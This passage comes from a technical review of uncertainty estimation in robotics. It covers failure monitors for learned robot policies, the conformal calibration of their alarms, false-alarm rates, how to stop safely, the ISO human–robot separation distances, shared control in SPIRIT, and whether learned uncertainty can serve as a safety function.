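| Photographs under a strong lamp | 88° | 9–15% |

Coverage in the study by Chenni and colleagues was much higher, at 80% in soft light and 66% under the lamp. Their keypoint discs grow when the network's confidence falls, while Dolgov's network outputs a pose without a confidence estimate. His result is therefore close to a worst case, but it shows how badly a calibrated region can fail when there is no signal that the lighting has changed.

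Dolgov also added artificial glare, blur and brightness changes to the network's training images. In the version of the network in the table, this reduced the average error in soft light from 67° to 57°. He had designed these effects for the strong lamp, but under that lamp the error changed no more than it did between repeated training runs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a network's uncertainty cannot reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate the two, so it can confidently label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture happens to contain one of those features. A familiar but ambiguous picture, meanwhile, produces high uncertainty and can be mistaken for an unfamiliar one.

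Another approach is to measure how far the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer, lie from those of the training images. This fails if the network discards the information that makes the input unusual. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Feature distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats.

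These experiments used classifiers, but the argument probably also applies to pose estimators. A network can learn to find a bracket's corners without encoding whether the bracket is painted or bare. It may also miss a hole that has moved in a new version of the part, even though the planned grasp may put a finger there.

Better uncertainty methods reduce the problem but don't solve it. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on 51 kinds of household objects and then tested it on new kinds. A plain network gave an unfamiliar object higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one in 66% of comparisons. Dropout raised this to 78%, but some of the new objects still received low uncertainty. *probly* (2026) compared methods on everyday photographs and found evidential networks among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images, which fits the earlier criticism of their epistemic uncertainty.

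A separate model can instead learn which features are common in the training data. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a normalizing flow for this, a network that transforms a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. If the training features form separate clusters, a flow that starts from a single bell curve tends to assign too much probability to the gaps between them, so an unfamiliar input that falls in a gap looks normal. Starting from a distribution with a separate part for each type of object avoids this. The method works with an existing object detector, and the researchers demonstrated it on a real robot. But it cannot recover information that the detector's features have lost, and Li and colleagues found that models of this kind also have fundamental limits.

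A pose estimate can also be correct when the input is unfamiliar. A bracket with a new scratch may look unlike every training image, yet the estimator may locate it to within a millimetre. A robot that refused every unfamiliar part would leave many good ones in the bin. A warning that the input is unfamiliar is more useful as a reason to look again or require a depth test, because these check the pose itself.

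## How can a robot notice during a task that something is wrong?

All the checks described so far need an estimated pose, and many newer robots never calculate one. Instead, a network called a policy takes in camera images, often with a written instruction, and outputs the next few movements. It usually learns from human demonstrations. Such a robot can reach for the wrong place, but a program has no estimated pose to compare with the image.

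Some failures begin only after the robot has started. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape. When they twisted the rope about its own axis beforehand, it bent differently and sprang back after the arm had laid one end on the table. Nothing in the first camera image indicated this, but a monitor, a program that tracks the robot throughout the task, could still detect it.

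### What a monitor can watch

Unfamiliar camera images can signal that something is wrong. FIPER, the monitor that Römer, Kobras and colleagues built, measures unfamiliarity with two extra networks. Both take the policy's internal description of an image and output a list of numbers. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The distance between the two lists is the unfamiliarity score, which is small for images similar to those from successful runs and tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

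FIPER also measures how scattered the policy's possible actions are. The policy starts from random numbers, so it can generate many alternative movements from the same image (30 at a time for the rope). FIPER divides space into cells, counts how many sampled positions fall in each, and calculates the entropy. Two tight groups of equal size give 1 bit however far apart they are, while samples spread evenly over eight cells give 3 bits. Variance would be misleading because it is large when half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though both routes are fine.

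FIPER tracks two scores, one for how unfamiliar the scene is and one for how scattered the policy's actions are. It adds up each score over recent time steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Using either score alone would cause more false alarms, because a policy can cope with many unfamiliar scenes and its actions are sometimes briefly scattered in successful runs.

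Another signal is disagreement between networks. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, study policies that use flow matching, the method described earlier for generating poses. Here it turns random numbers into a sequence of movements in small steps. At several of these steps, the program compares the velocity v₁ from the robot's own network with the velocity v₂ from a second network trained separately:

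disagreement = sum over steps of (s / (1 − s)) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖² × step size

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movements. The weight is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so differences count 16 times as much when the movements are nearly complete. As with any ensemble, the score misses errors that both networks share. The comparison added 89 milliseconds to the 170 that the policy needed to plan its next movements.

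A monitor can also predict what should happen next. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model on only successful runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The world model is a network that predicts the next camera images and joint readings. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a compressed description of the images. The monitor can use either the average standard deviation (prediction uncertainty) or the difference between the prediction and the actual next images (prediction error).

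Sometimes each movement looks normal but the result is wrong, as when a robot sets a cup down on the wrong side of a plate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the centre of every object in the image to catch such mistakes. The better of its two scores adds up how far each object strays from its paths in the demonstrations and how much the correlations between the objects' movements have changed.

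On four tasks from a public dataset, the correlation between this monitor's alarms and actual failures was 0.68, compared with 0.22 for the best competing method. The dataset has ten tasks, but the researchers left out those with soft objects or liquids, which their method cannot represent. The monitor also cannot detect that an object is in the right place but facing the wrong way, because it tracks only the centres of objects. Rolland and colleagues suggest adding 6D poses to fix this.

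None of these signals requires examples of failure, but *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on runs labelled as successes or failures. At each time step, the network uses the policy's internal numbers to predict whether the run will fail. The training data also include tasks repeated with added clutter, extra objects or reworded instructions, to cover more of what the robot may meet later.

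### Setting the alarm from successful runs

Failures on a real robot are hard to collect, so researchers usually use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from successful runs. If each of 50 independent time steps had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would have at least one. Researchers therefore set the threshold using only the highest score from each run.

The threshold least prone to false alarms is the highest score among the n successful runs. By the same ranking argument as for pose errors, a new exchangeable run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, so with seven runs the method can guarantee that at most 7/8, or 87.5%, of successful runs will pass without a false alarm. This is again only an average over calibration sets, and with so few runs, the share for an unlucky set can be much lower.

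| Successful runs used | Highest promise | Runs without a false alarm, unluckiest 1 in 20 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 87.5% | below 65% |
| 10 | 90.9% | below 74% |
| 20 | 95.2% | below 86% |
| 50 | 98.0% | below 94% |

Ward and colleagues used seven runs, and both studies led by Römer used ten per task on real robots. Römer, Kobras and colleagues averaged FIPER's results over ten levels from 90% to 99%, but ten runs can support a guarantee only at the 90% level. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

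Rolland and colleagues call their level approximate because they take an ordinary percentile of the calibration scores, without conformal prediction's correction for small samples. With seven runs and a target of 85%, the ordinary percentile is the second-highest score, and on average only 75% of new successful runs stay below it. The correction would raise the threshold to the highest score.

Their tests also show that an engineer cannot predict the alarm rate from the stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps, and with a tolerance of 99%, only 10% to 15%. The tolerance refers to whole runs, so it is not directly comparable with these per-step rates.

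The cable study has a similar problem. Ward and colleagues aimed to avoid false alarms in 85% of normal runs. They split 14 normal runs at random 32 times, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. With a correct conformal threshold, even random scores should have reached that rate on average, but they avoided false alarms in only 55% of runs. The small number of runs, which Ward and colleagues give as the reason for such mismatches, would make individual splits vary but wouldn't lower the average this much, so they probably didn't use the corrected threshold.

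A single threshold for the whole run can also delay alarms, because scores are often lowest at the start. FIPER's best results come from a separate threshold for each time step, based on the mean and spread of successful runs' scores at that step. This version has no guarantee for the whole run. It also assumes that successful runs have similar timing, so a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt may trigger a false alarm simply because it is late.

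### How many failures do the monitors catch?

The table compares the main results. The last column gives the time of the first alarm, averaged over the failures caught, as a share of the longest run's length.

| Monitor and test | Test runs | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five tasks | 1,540 | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER with a conformal threshold that varies over time | 1,540 | 72% | 16% | 47% |
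| Network disagreement, simulated household tasks | 1,800 | 92% | 34% | 32% |
| Network disagreement, real arm | 152 | 60% | 13% | 51% |
| Prediction uncertainty, cables | 16 | 95% | 12% | not measured |
| Prediction error, cables | 16 | 88% | 12% | not measured |

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER in simulation on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object, and with real robots on folding the rope and pushing a chair under a table. Each task with a real robot had only 20 test runs. With the rope, the monitor caught all ten failures but also raised an alarm in about three of the ten successful runs. The researchers chose the type of threshold and the number of time steps to add up based on results from the test runs, so the figures in the first row are probably somewhat better than they would be on new runs. When FIPER raised an alarm if either signal was high,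 instead of requiring both, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

In the network disagreement study, a real robot arm put a bowl on a plate, stacked a bowl on three others, or placed a Lego brick in a drawer and closed it. The researchers added unfamiliar objects to the background, such as fruit or a pan, and 85 of the 152 runs succeeded. The detection rate averaged 60%, ranging from 86% for the bowl and plate to 30% for the drawer.

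Römer, Seeliger and colleagues also tested FIPER's two signals separately on these runs. The unfamiliarity signal detected 98% of failures but raised false alarms in 60% of successful runs, probably because it reacted to harmless background objects. The scattered-actions signal detected only 22% of failures. Requiring both signals at these thresholds would therefore have detected at most 22%, compared with 92% in FIPER's own tests. The two sets of tests used different thresholds and policies, but a detection rate measured on one robot is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

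Network disagreement caught only 38% of failures in a simulation where the scenes resembled the training data. The robot's policy had learned from just 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of its runs. Two networks trained on the same few demonstrations may predict the same movement even when it does not work.

The times in the table don't show how long before the mishap the alarm came. An alarm halfway through a run may come before or after the robot drops a bowl. The interval between scores can also delay the alarm. The real arm moved for one second before the policy planned again, and the monitor produced a new score only then. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel half a metre in that time.

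In the cable study, nine of the 16 test runs were failures, mostly dropped cables. Prediction uncertainty caught 95.1% of them on average over the random splits and prediction error caught 87.5%, a difference of less than one run. Ward and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the better signal because a prediction can be right by luck in an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible, but nine failures are too few to establish it. Uncertainty does have the practical advantage of being available before the next images arrive.

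A technician steered the cable robot remotely, so the study doesn't show how well the monitor would work with a learned policy. In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply while the robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in. The robot then dropped the cable, and the uncertainty returned to normal once the cable was out of view. An alarm based on this signal therefore has to stay on until someone clears it, or the robot may carry on without the cable.

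Rajaprakash and colleagues report their main results as F1 scores, each averaged over nine thresholds. An F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect monitor scores 1. They trained SAFE, an earlier monitor of the same design, without the altered runs.

| Policy on a real arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
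| π₀-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The altered runs helped with both policies, but for π₀ an alarm that is always on scores higher than either monitor. This is partly a flaw in the measure, because F1 does not count successful runs in which a monitor correctly stays silent. A constant alarm therefore scores well when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. Averaging over thresholds also lowers the monitors' scores, because they catch few failures at the strictest thresholds.

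In a further test, a monitor trained on simulated runs and calibrated on real ones did better than one that used only the smaller set of real runs. Training in simulation could therefore avoid many deliberate failures on a real robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding altered runs does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

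In these tests, a large share of the runs failed. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, so with the same monitor, a larger share of the alarms would be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of successful tasks. It would catch 9 failures and raise 99 false alarms in the 990 successful tasks, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in 12, would be real.

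The next table applies the published rates to the same 1,000 tasks.

| Monitor | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (90% caught, 10% false alarms) | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| FIPER, five tasks | 356 | 9 | 3% |
| Network disagreement, real arm | 135 | 6 | 4% |
| Prediction uncertainty, cables | 129 | 10 | 7% |

In the tests on the real arm, about 78% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but that share was high because 67 of the 152 runs failed. If only 1% of tasks failed, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since many of the false alarms in the tests came from scenes that the researchers had deliberately made unfamiliar.

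For half of its alarms to be real, the example monitor could raise only 9 false alarms in 990 successful tasks, a rate of 0.9%. Conformal prediction needs at least 109 successful runs to guarantee a rate that low. With the stricter threshold, the monitor would also miss more failures.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose that after each alarm, the robot runs another check that also catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successful tasks. If the two checks err independently, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. But checks that rely on the same camera may both react to a new lamp or a strange object in the background, and then the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

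### What should the robot do after an alarm?

As with checks before a grasp, the right threshold depends on the burden of checking alarms and the harm from missed failures. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, the example monitor's 108 alarms take 108 minutes and catch 9 failures, or 12 minutes per failure caught. This is worthwhile only if a failure would waste more than 12 minutes and the check comes in time to prevent it. At FIPER's published rates, checking takes about 39 minutes per failure caught. If the robot can check each alarm by itself in two seconds, the 108 alarms take less than four minutes.

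Römer, Kobras and colleagues write that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery and on shared assembly lines than in logistics, where a misplaced parcel is often harmless but a person has to check every false alarm. They also warn that FIPER's average accuracy of 78%, with failed and successful runs weighted equally, may be too low for an assembly line that needs reliable warnings and few interruptions.

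Stopping is not always safe. An arm that has not yet touched anything can usually stop or back away safely. Once the arm holds an object, cutting the power may release the grip, and a suction gripper drops its load when it loses its vacuum. The arm may therefore have to stop moving while the gripper stays powered.

Even a firm grip can fail if the arm stops too quickly. Suppose two fingers each press on the sides of a 1 kg part with 15 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The fingers can then support 15 newtons, and the part weighs 9.8 newtons. If the arm is lowering the part at 1 metre per second and slows evenly to a stop in 0.1 seconds, the fingers need to support 19.8 newtons, so the part slips. Stopping in 0.2 seconds requires 14.8 newtons, which is just within the limit, but the arm travels 10 cm instead of 5 cm before it stops. During this gentler stop, the part would hit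 a person or obstacle 7 cm below it.

After the arm stops, it still has to put the object down. Holding still gives a person time to look, but a badly gripped part may continue to slip, and an open container may spill. Lowering the object onto a clear surface is often better if the robot can locate one. If the monitor raised its alarm because the camera view became unreliable, the same policy may not be able to do that. An engineer can choose a set-down place in advance and program a slow, fixed movement to it, but the path also has to be clear.

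If a robot freezes during an insertion, its arm can keep pressing the part against the hole. The robot then has to reduce the force first, and pulling straight back may damage a partly plugged-in cable. The response to an alarm therefore has to depend on the stage of the task. A policy that maps images directly to movements doesn't necessarily output that stage, so a separate program may have to infer it from the gripper's opening and the measured forces.

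## What does uncertainty estimation add when people work with the robot?

A robot that stops because it is unsure often needs a person to decide what happens next, and that person may then be within reach of the arm. Uncertainty estimates can help protect people near a robot and divide a task between the robot and a person. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between uncertainty for safety and uncertainty for partial automation. Its example of partial automation is a factory where software inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a human inspector, so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 leave with a defect. Protecting people requires far lower error rates.

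### How far must a robot stay from a person?

Many robots work without a fence. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when that distance gets too short. The minimum, called the protective separation distance, has to leave the robot enough room to stop before the two meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

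S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty of the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty of the robot's own position.

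ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, includes most of the specification's requirements. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the distance formulas are now in the standard's Annex L. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in safety standards, while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The last two values in the table are assumptions.

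| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Allowance for a reaching hand | | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty of the robot's position | | 0.01 |
| Total without the person's position uncertainty | | 1.00 |

To move at full speed, the robot has to stay 1.05 m from a person if the uncertainty in the person's position is 0.05 m, and 1.20 m away if it is 0.20 m. The smaller value is realistic when the sensors have a good view, since *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) puts the uncertainty of current tracking sensors at up to a few centimetres. When the person is 1.10 m away, the robot can keep its full speed if the uncertainty is 0.05 m, but has to slow to about 0.88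 m/s if it is 0.20 m.

Computing time can cancel this gain. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both the person and the robot keep moving. A method that reduces the position uncertainty from 0.20 m to 0.05 m therefore brings no benefit if it takes 0.06 seconds longer. This is a strong argument against running a large network many times per image.

The other terms often matter more than the position uncertainty. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* calculates a distance of 0.35 m for a small, slow arm, of which the two position uncertainties make up 0.04 m. This assumes that a person approaches at 0.8 m/s, and at 1.6 m/s the distance would be 0.53 m.

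In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance grows from 1.90 m to 2.86 m when a robot's condition worsens. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, a slower reaction for 0.16 m, and greater sensing uncertainty for 0.10 m. An accurate uncertainty estimate is of little use if the other numbers in the distance formula are out of date.

Whether a sensor can detect an arm can also matter more than its accuracy. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, applies the 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors. This edition has separate terms for the position uncertainties of the person and the machine. The guide compares sensors that all have a position uncertainty of 50 mm for the person. A sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm across requires a distance of 0.97 m,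 because only a forearm and hand can get through undetected. One that reliably detects only objects at least 70 mm across requires 1.45 m, because a whole outstretched arm can get through.

### Can a network track people reliably enough?

The calculations above use one fixed value for the position uncertainty. A network that tracks people could instead supply a small value when the view is clear and a larger one when part of the body is hidden. This is safe only if the stated uncertainty covers the actual error.

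Predicted uncertainty often does not match the actual error. *UMotion* (2025), which estimates body poses from wearable sensors, found that 85% of the errors it checked were within three predicted standard deviations, compared with the 99.7% expected if the uncertainties were correct and normally distributed. The estimates were most overconfident when the errors were large, so the system multiplies the predicted variance by ten, which roughly triples the standard deviation.

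*You Only Flow Once* (2026) reports better results for a network that estimates body poses from radar. The network's coverage closely matched its stated confidence at every level, while two of the comparison models were severely overconfident. The predicted spread was largest for hands and feet, which reflect little radar. This is a disadvantage near a robot, where the hands are often the closest part of the body.

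*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* describes a system that uses learned estimates directly to protect people. One network locates 13 body joints in camera images and estimates the uncertainty of each. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds. The system then uses conformal prediction to put a sphere around each predicted joint position. Each sphere should contain the joint's true position with a probability of 99.99%.

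Before each short motion, the control program checks whether the robot could still stop completely without entering the space the person might occupy. If it could not, the robot continues with the last motion that passed the check, which ends in a stop. This check compares the person's whole body with the robot's whole arm and replaces the single separation distance.

The researchers compared several ways of predicting where the person might be. The last column gives an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, which are contacts the check should have prevented.

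| Prediction | Median volume of the region | Joints outside the region | At most one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement up to 2 metres per second | 0.686 m³ | 5 per million | 6 million hours |
| Learned, without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 per million | 62 hours |
| Learned, separate threshold for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 160 per million | 1.05 million hours |
| Learned, one threshold for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 1 per million | 52 million hours |

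Without conformal calibration, the network's uncertainties were far too small to protect anyone. With separate thresholds, the regions were 7.6 times smaller than under the worst-case assumption, which allows for any movement, but the limit on the failure rate was almost six times higher. The single threshold looks better than the worst-case assumption on both measures. However, its largest 5% of regions exceeded 6.4 m³, about twice the corresponding figure for the worst-case assumption, so the robot would probably stop more often at those moments.

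The failure rate comes from multiplying three numbers:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance of a wrong prediction × chance that a wrong prediction leads to contact

The robot makes 900,000 checks per hour, and at most 1.3% of predictions have a joint outside its sphere. To estimate how often these wrong predictions would lead to dangerous contact, the researchers placed them at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times and counted four dangerous contacts. After allowing for chance, they put the rate at no more than about 8 in 100 billion.

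The third number depends heavily on how close people come to the robot. In the simulation, the person was somewhere within 10 m of the robot and in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone in its path for the whole hour would be exposed for 26 times as long. If the risk grows in proportion, the limit becomes one dangerous failure in about 40,000 hours.

The evidence also comes from only two people in one public dataset, one for calibration and one for testing, and the researchers left out movements faster than 2 metres per second. Conformal prediction cannot guarantee that the movements of a third person, perhaps carrying a box or wearing a loose coat, will be exchangeable with theirs.

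The separate detector for unfamiliar inputs hardly helped in this test. It distinguished the normal images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but it removed only 2 of the 436 wrong predictions. The detector's two parts also took about 45 of the system's 66 milliseconds per prediction. At the speeds in the earlier example, that delay adds about 12 cm to the separation distance. In tests with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of trials.

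A learned tracker can also be useful when it plays no part in protecting people. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera to record where people walked and stood around two factory robots over several shifts. A certified laser scanner continued to protect people by stopping the robot whenever someone entered a fixed area called the protective field.

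A large field allows the robot to move fast, but the robot often stops for people who are only walking past. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. The software replays the recorded movements for each permitted field size, counts the stops and recommends the size that loses the least time. A safety engineer then decides whether to adopt it.

In one cell, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but two cells are too few for a general estimate. A tracking error in this arrangement can lead to a poor recommendation but cannot stop the scanner from working. Bajrami and colleagues report that the companies would not otherwise have allowed the camera into their cells. They expect that adjusting the field while the robot is running would be much harder, because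 the tracker would have to meet the standards for safety equipment.

### Handing control to a person

Uncertainty about an object's pose can determine how much of a task the robot does itself. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a crane and steadies itself with propellers. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the system for work on industrial pipes that are hard for people to reach. A remote operator sees the scene through a headset and moves a second arm, which passes on the forces acting on the robot.

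The robot has a 3D model of the site. A network aligns the points measured by its sensor with the relevant part of this model, which gives the pose of the valve or pipe. The software then helps the operator by pulling the arm towards the target:

force on the arm = a × operator's command + (1 − a) × software's guidance

where a is ½ when the network is confident and 1 when it is not. At a = 1, the guidance is off and the operator has full control.

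The uncertainty comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on how similar a new input is to the training inputs. For a single output, the variance is

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x) + σ²

where x is the new input, X is the set of training inputs, K contains the similarities between the training inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The similarity k of two inputs is high if adjusting the network's weights would change its outputs for both in the same way.

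With only one training input, the matrix calculation becomes a division. Suppose the similarity of any input to itself is 100 mm² and the noise variance is 4 mm². A new input with a similarity of 95 mm² to the training input then has a variance of 100 − 95²/104 + 4 = 17 mm², or a standard deviation of about 4 mm. If the similarity is only 20 mm², the standard deviation rises to 10 mm.

This calculation needs no repeated runs of the network, so it adds almost no delay. In simulated tests, it gave a better negative log-likelihood than evidential networks or conformal prediction. However, it covers only the network's last layers, to save computation. If the earlier layers discard whatever makes an input unusual, the input will still seem familiar, as happened with the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

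The guidance switches off when the total variance, summed over the three position and three rotation components, exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at the upper end of the values seen under normal conditions. The sum mixes units. If positions are in metres and rotations in radians, a standard deviation of 10 mm adds 0.0001 to the total, while one of 5° adds 0.0076, or 76 times as much. A large position error could go unnoticed if the threshold is high enough to allow for ordinary variation in rotation.

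Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the system to grasp a valve. They tried three forms of control with the perception system working normally, then two forms while it was failing. A trial counted as a failure after 500 seconds or if the participant gave up.

| Perception | Form of control | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Manual, with a video screen | 87% | 160 s |
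| Working | Manual, with force feedback and headset | 93% | 149 s |
| Working | SPIRIT | 100% | 62 s |
| Failing | Guidance that cannot be switched off | 40% | 335 s |
| Failing | SPIRIT | 100% | 78 s |

When perception worked, the guidance more than halved the completion time, and participants rated the task as less demanding. When perception failed, all nine people who could not complete the task with the permanent guidance completed it with SPIRIT, a difference so consistent that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

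The test is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a real failure. The researchers simulated the failure by adding random noise to the measured points, and in their earlier simulations they used noise well beyond a typical sensor's specifications. Such noise makes the input very different from the training data, which is the easiest case for this kind of uncertainty estimate. A clean scan that the network aligns with the wrong pipe would be a harder test.

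The comparison system was also easy to beat. Its guidance could not be switched off, and the researchers replaced the network's wrong output with a target that shook by 10 cm ten times a second, to avoid damaging the robot. A more informative comparison would let the operator switch the guidance off. SPIRIT already has a foot pedal for this, so the researchers could test how much automatic switching adds to the pedal.

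Under manual control with force feedback and a headset, participants took 149 seconds without any guidance, so turning the guidance off permanently would also have avoided most of the harm. They were faster with SPIRIT, taking 78 seconds under failure, although they had more practice by then.

A switch in control can surprise the operator. If the guidance software pulls the arm one way with 20 newtons and the operator pushes equally hard the other way, the forces cancel. When the guidance switches off, the operator's full 20 newtons suddenly act on the arm. SPIRIT displays its confidence and who has control. Participants found this helpful, but they rated their ability to anticipate the robot's actions at only 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 8.

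Lee and colleagues also demonstrated the system on real pipes and valves. They disturbed the perception system without warning the operator, and the guidance switched off until the measurements recovered. They note that the approach works only if a person can complete the task manually, and that it still needs testing on naturally occurring failures.

### When should a robot ask for help?

SPIRIT needs an operator at the controls throughout the task, but a robot that normally works alone has to decide when to interrupt someone. Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), for robots that use a language model to choose their next action.

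Suppose a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model lists several possible actions and scores each one. Conformal prediction, calibrated on other tasks with known answers, keeps every action that scores above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

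With coverage set at 85%, the robot should succeed in at least 85% of tasks like those used for calibration, if the person always chooses correctly. In simulation and on real robots, the method needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives to reach the same success rate. The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks for help, and a robot with a poor language model may ask nearly every time.

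The method addresses unclear instructions, but it could also apply to grasps. The robot should ask only when no single grasp is likely enough to succeed for all the poses that remain possible. If it asked whenever several poses remained possible, it would interrupt someone needlessly over the mug with the hidden handle, even though it can grip that mug by the rim.

The person's time also limits how many robots can rely on their help. If each robot asks for help every ten minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, 20 robots would keep one person constantly busy. Because requests arrive at irregular times, robots would have to wait for help even with well under 20 robots.

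### Can a learned uncertainty estimate be a safety function?

A safety function is something the control system does to protect people, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. The standard ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of these functions in performance levels from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for robots that share a space with people, allows between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 1 million hours. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, the previous edition of ISO 10218-2 often required level d for all safety functions, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each function according to its risk.

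Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that a neural network cannot be made safe on its own, because safety is a property of the whole system. The 2025 robot standard similarly avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task.

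Aravantinos and Schlicht see uncertainty estimation as a possible way to detect faults during operation. Engineers first have to list the faults that matter, such as a missed pedestrian or an error of more than 10° in an object's direction. They also need a way to detect each fault and a planned reaction to it. Because a fault is either present or absent, an uncertainty estimate needs a threshold before it can be used to detect one.

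Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it very hard to check whether an uncertainty value is realistic, and propose measuring the share of faults that an uncertainty threshold catches, which safety engineers call diagnostic coverage. If a person tracker makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the detector has to catch more than 99.9% of those errors to reach level d. The task monitors described earlier caught between 60% and 95% of failures, and a stricter threshold would cause more false alarms.

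A difficulty with this proposal is that engineers normally use such detectors for random hardware faults. Software repeats a mistake whenever it receives the same input, so engineers are expected to find and remove the mistake instead of estimating how often it occurs. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that neural networks behave partly like hardware, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image can change the output unpredictably.

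The comparison holds for a single error but not for redundancy. Two identical sensors rarely wear out at the same moment, but two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image. A second channel that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner, protects much better against these shared errors.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* acknowledges this limit. Its bound of one dangerous failure in 1.05 million hours is just within level d, which the paper describes as necessary but not sufficient. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, diagnostic coverage, and protection against software faults and against a single cause that disables several parts at once. The system has only one channel, so it cannot by itself meet the fault-tolerance requirements.

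Position uncertainty also doesn't cover the most dangerous error, which is missing a person entirely. A person the network misses has no estimated position and therefore no position uncertainty. The system in that paper treats an image without a person as an unfamiliar input, which is cautious, but it assumes exactly one person is always present. If it finds one of two people, it may not detect that it missed the other.

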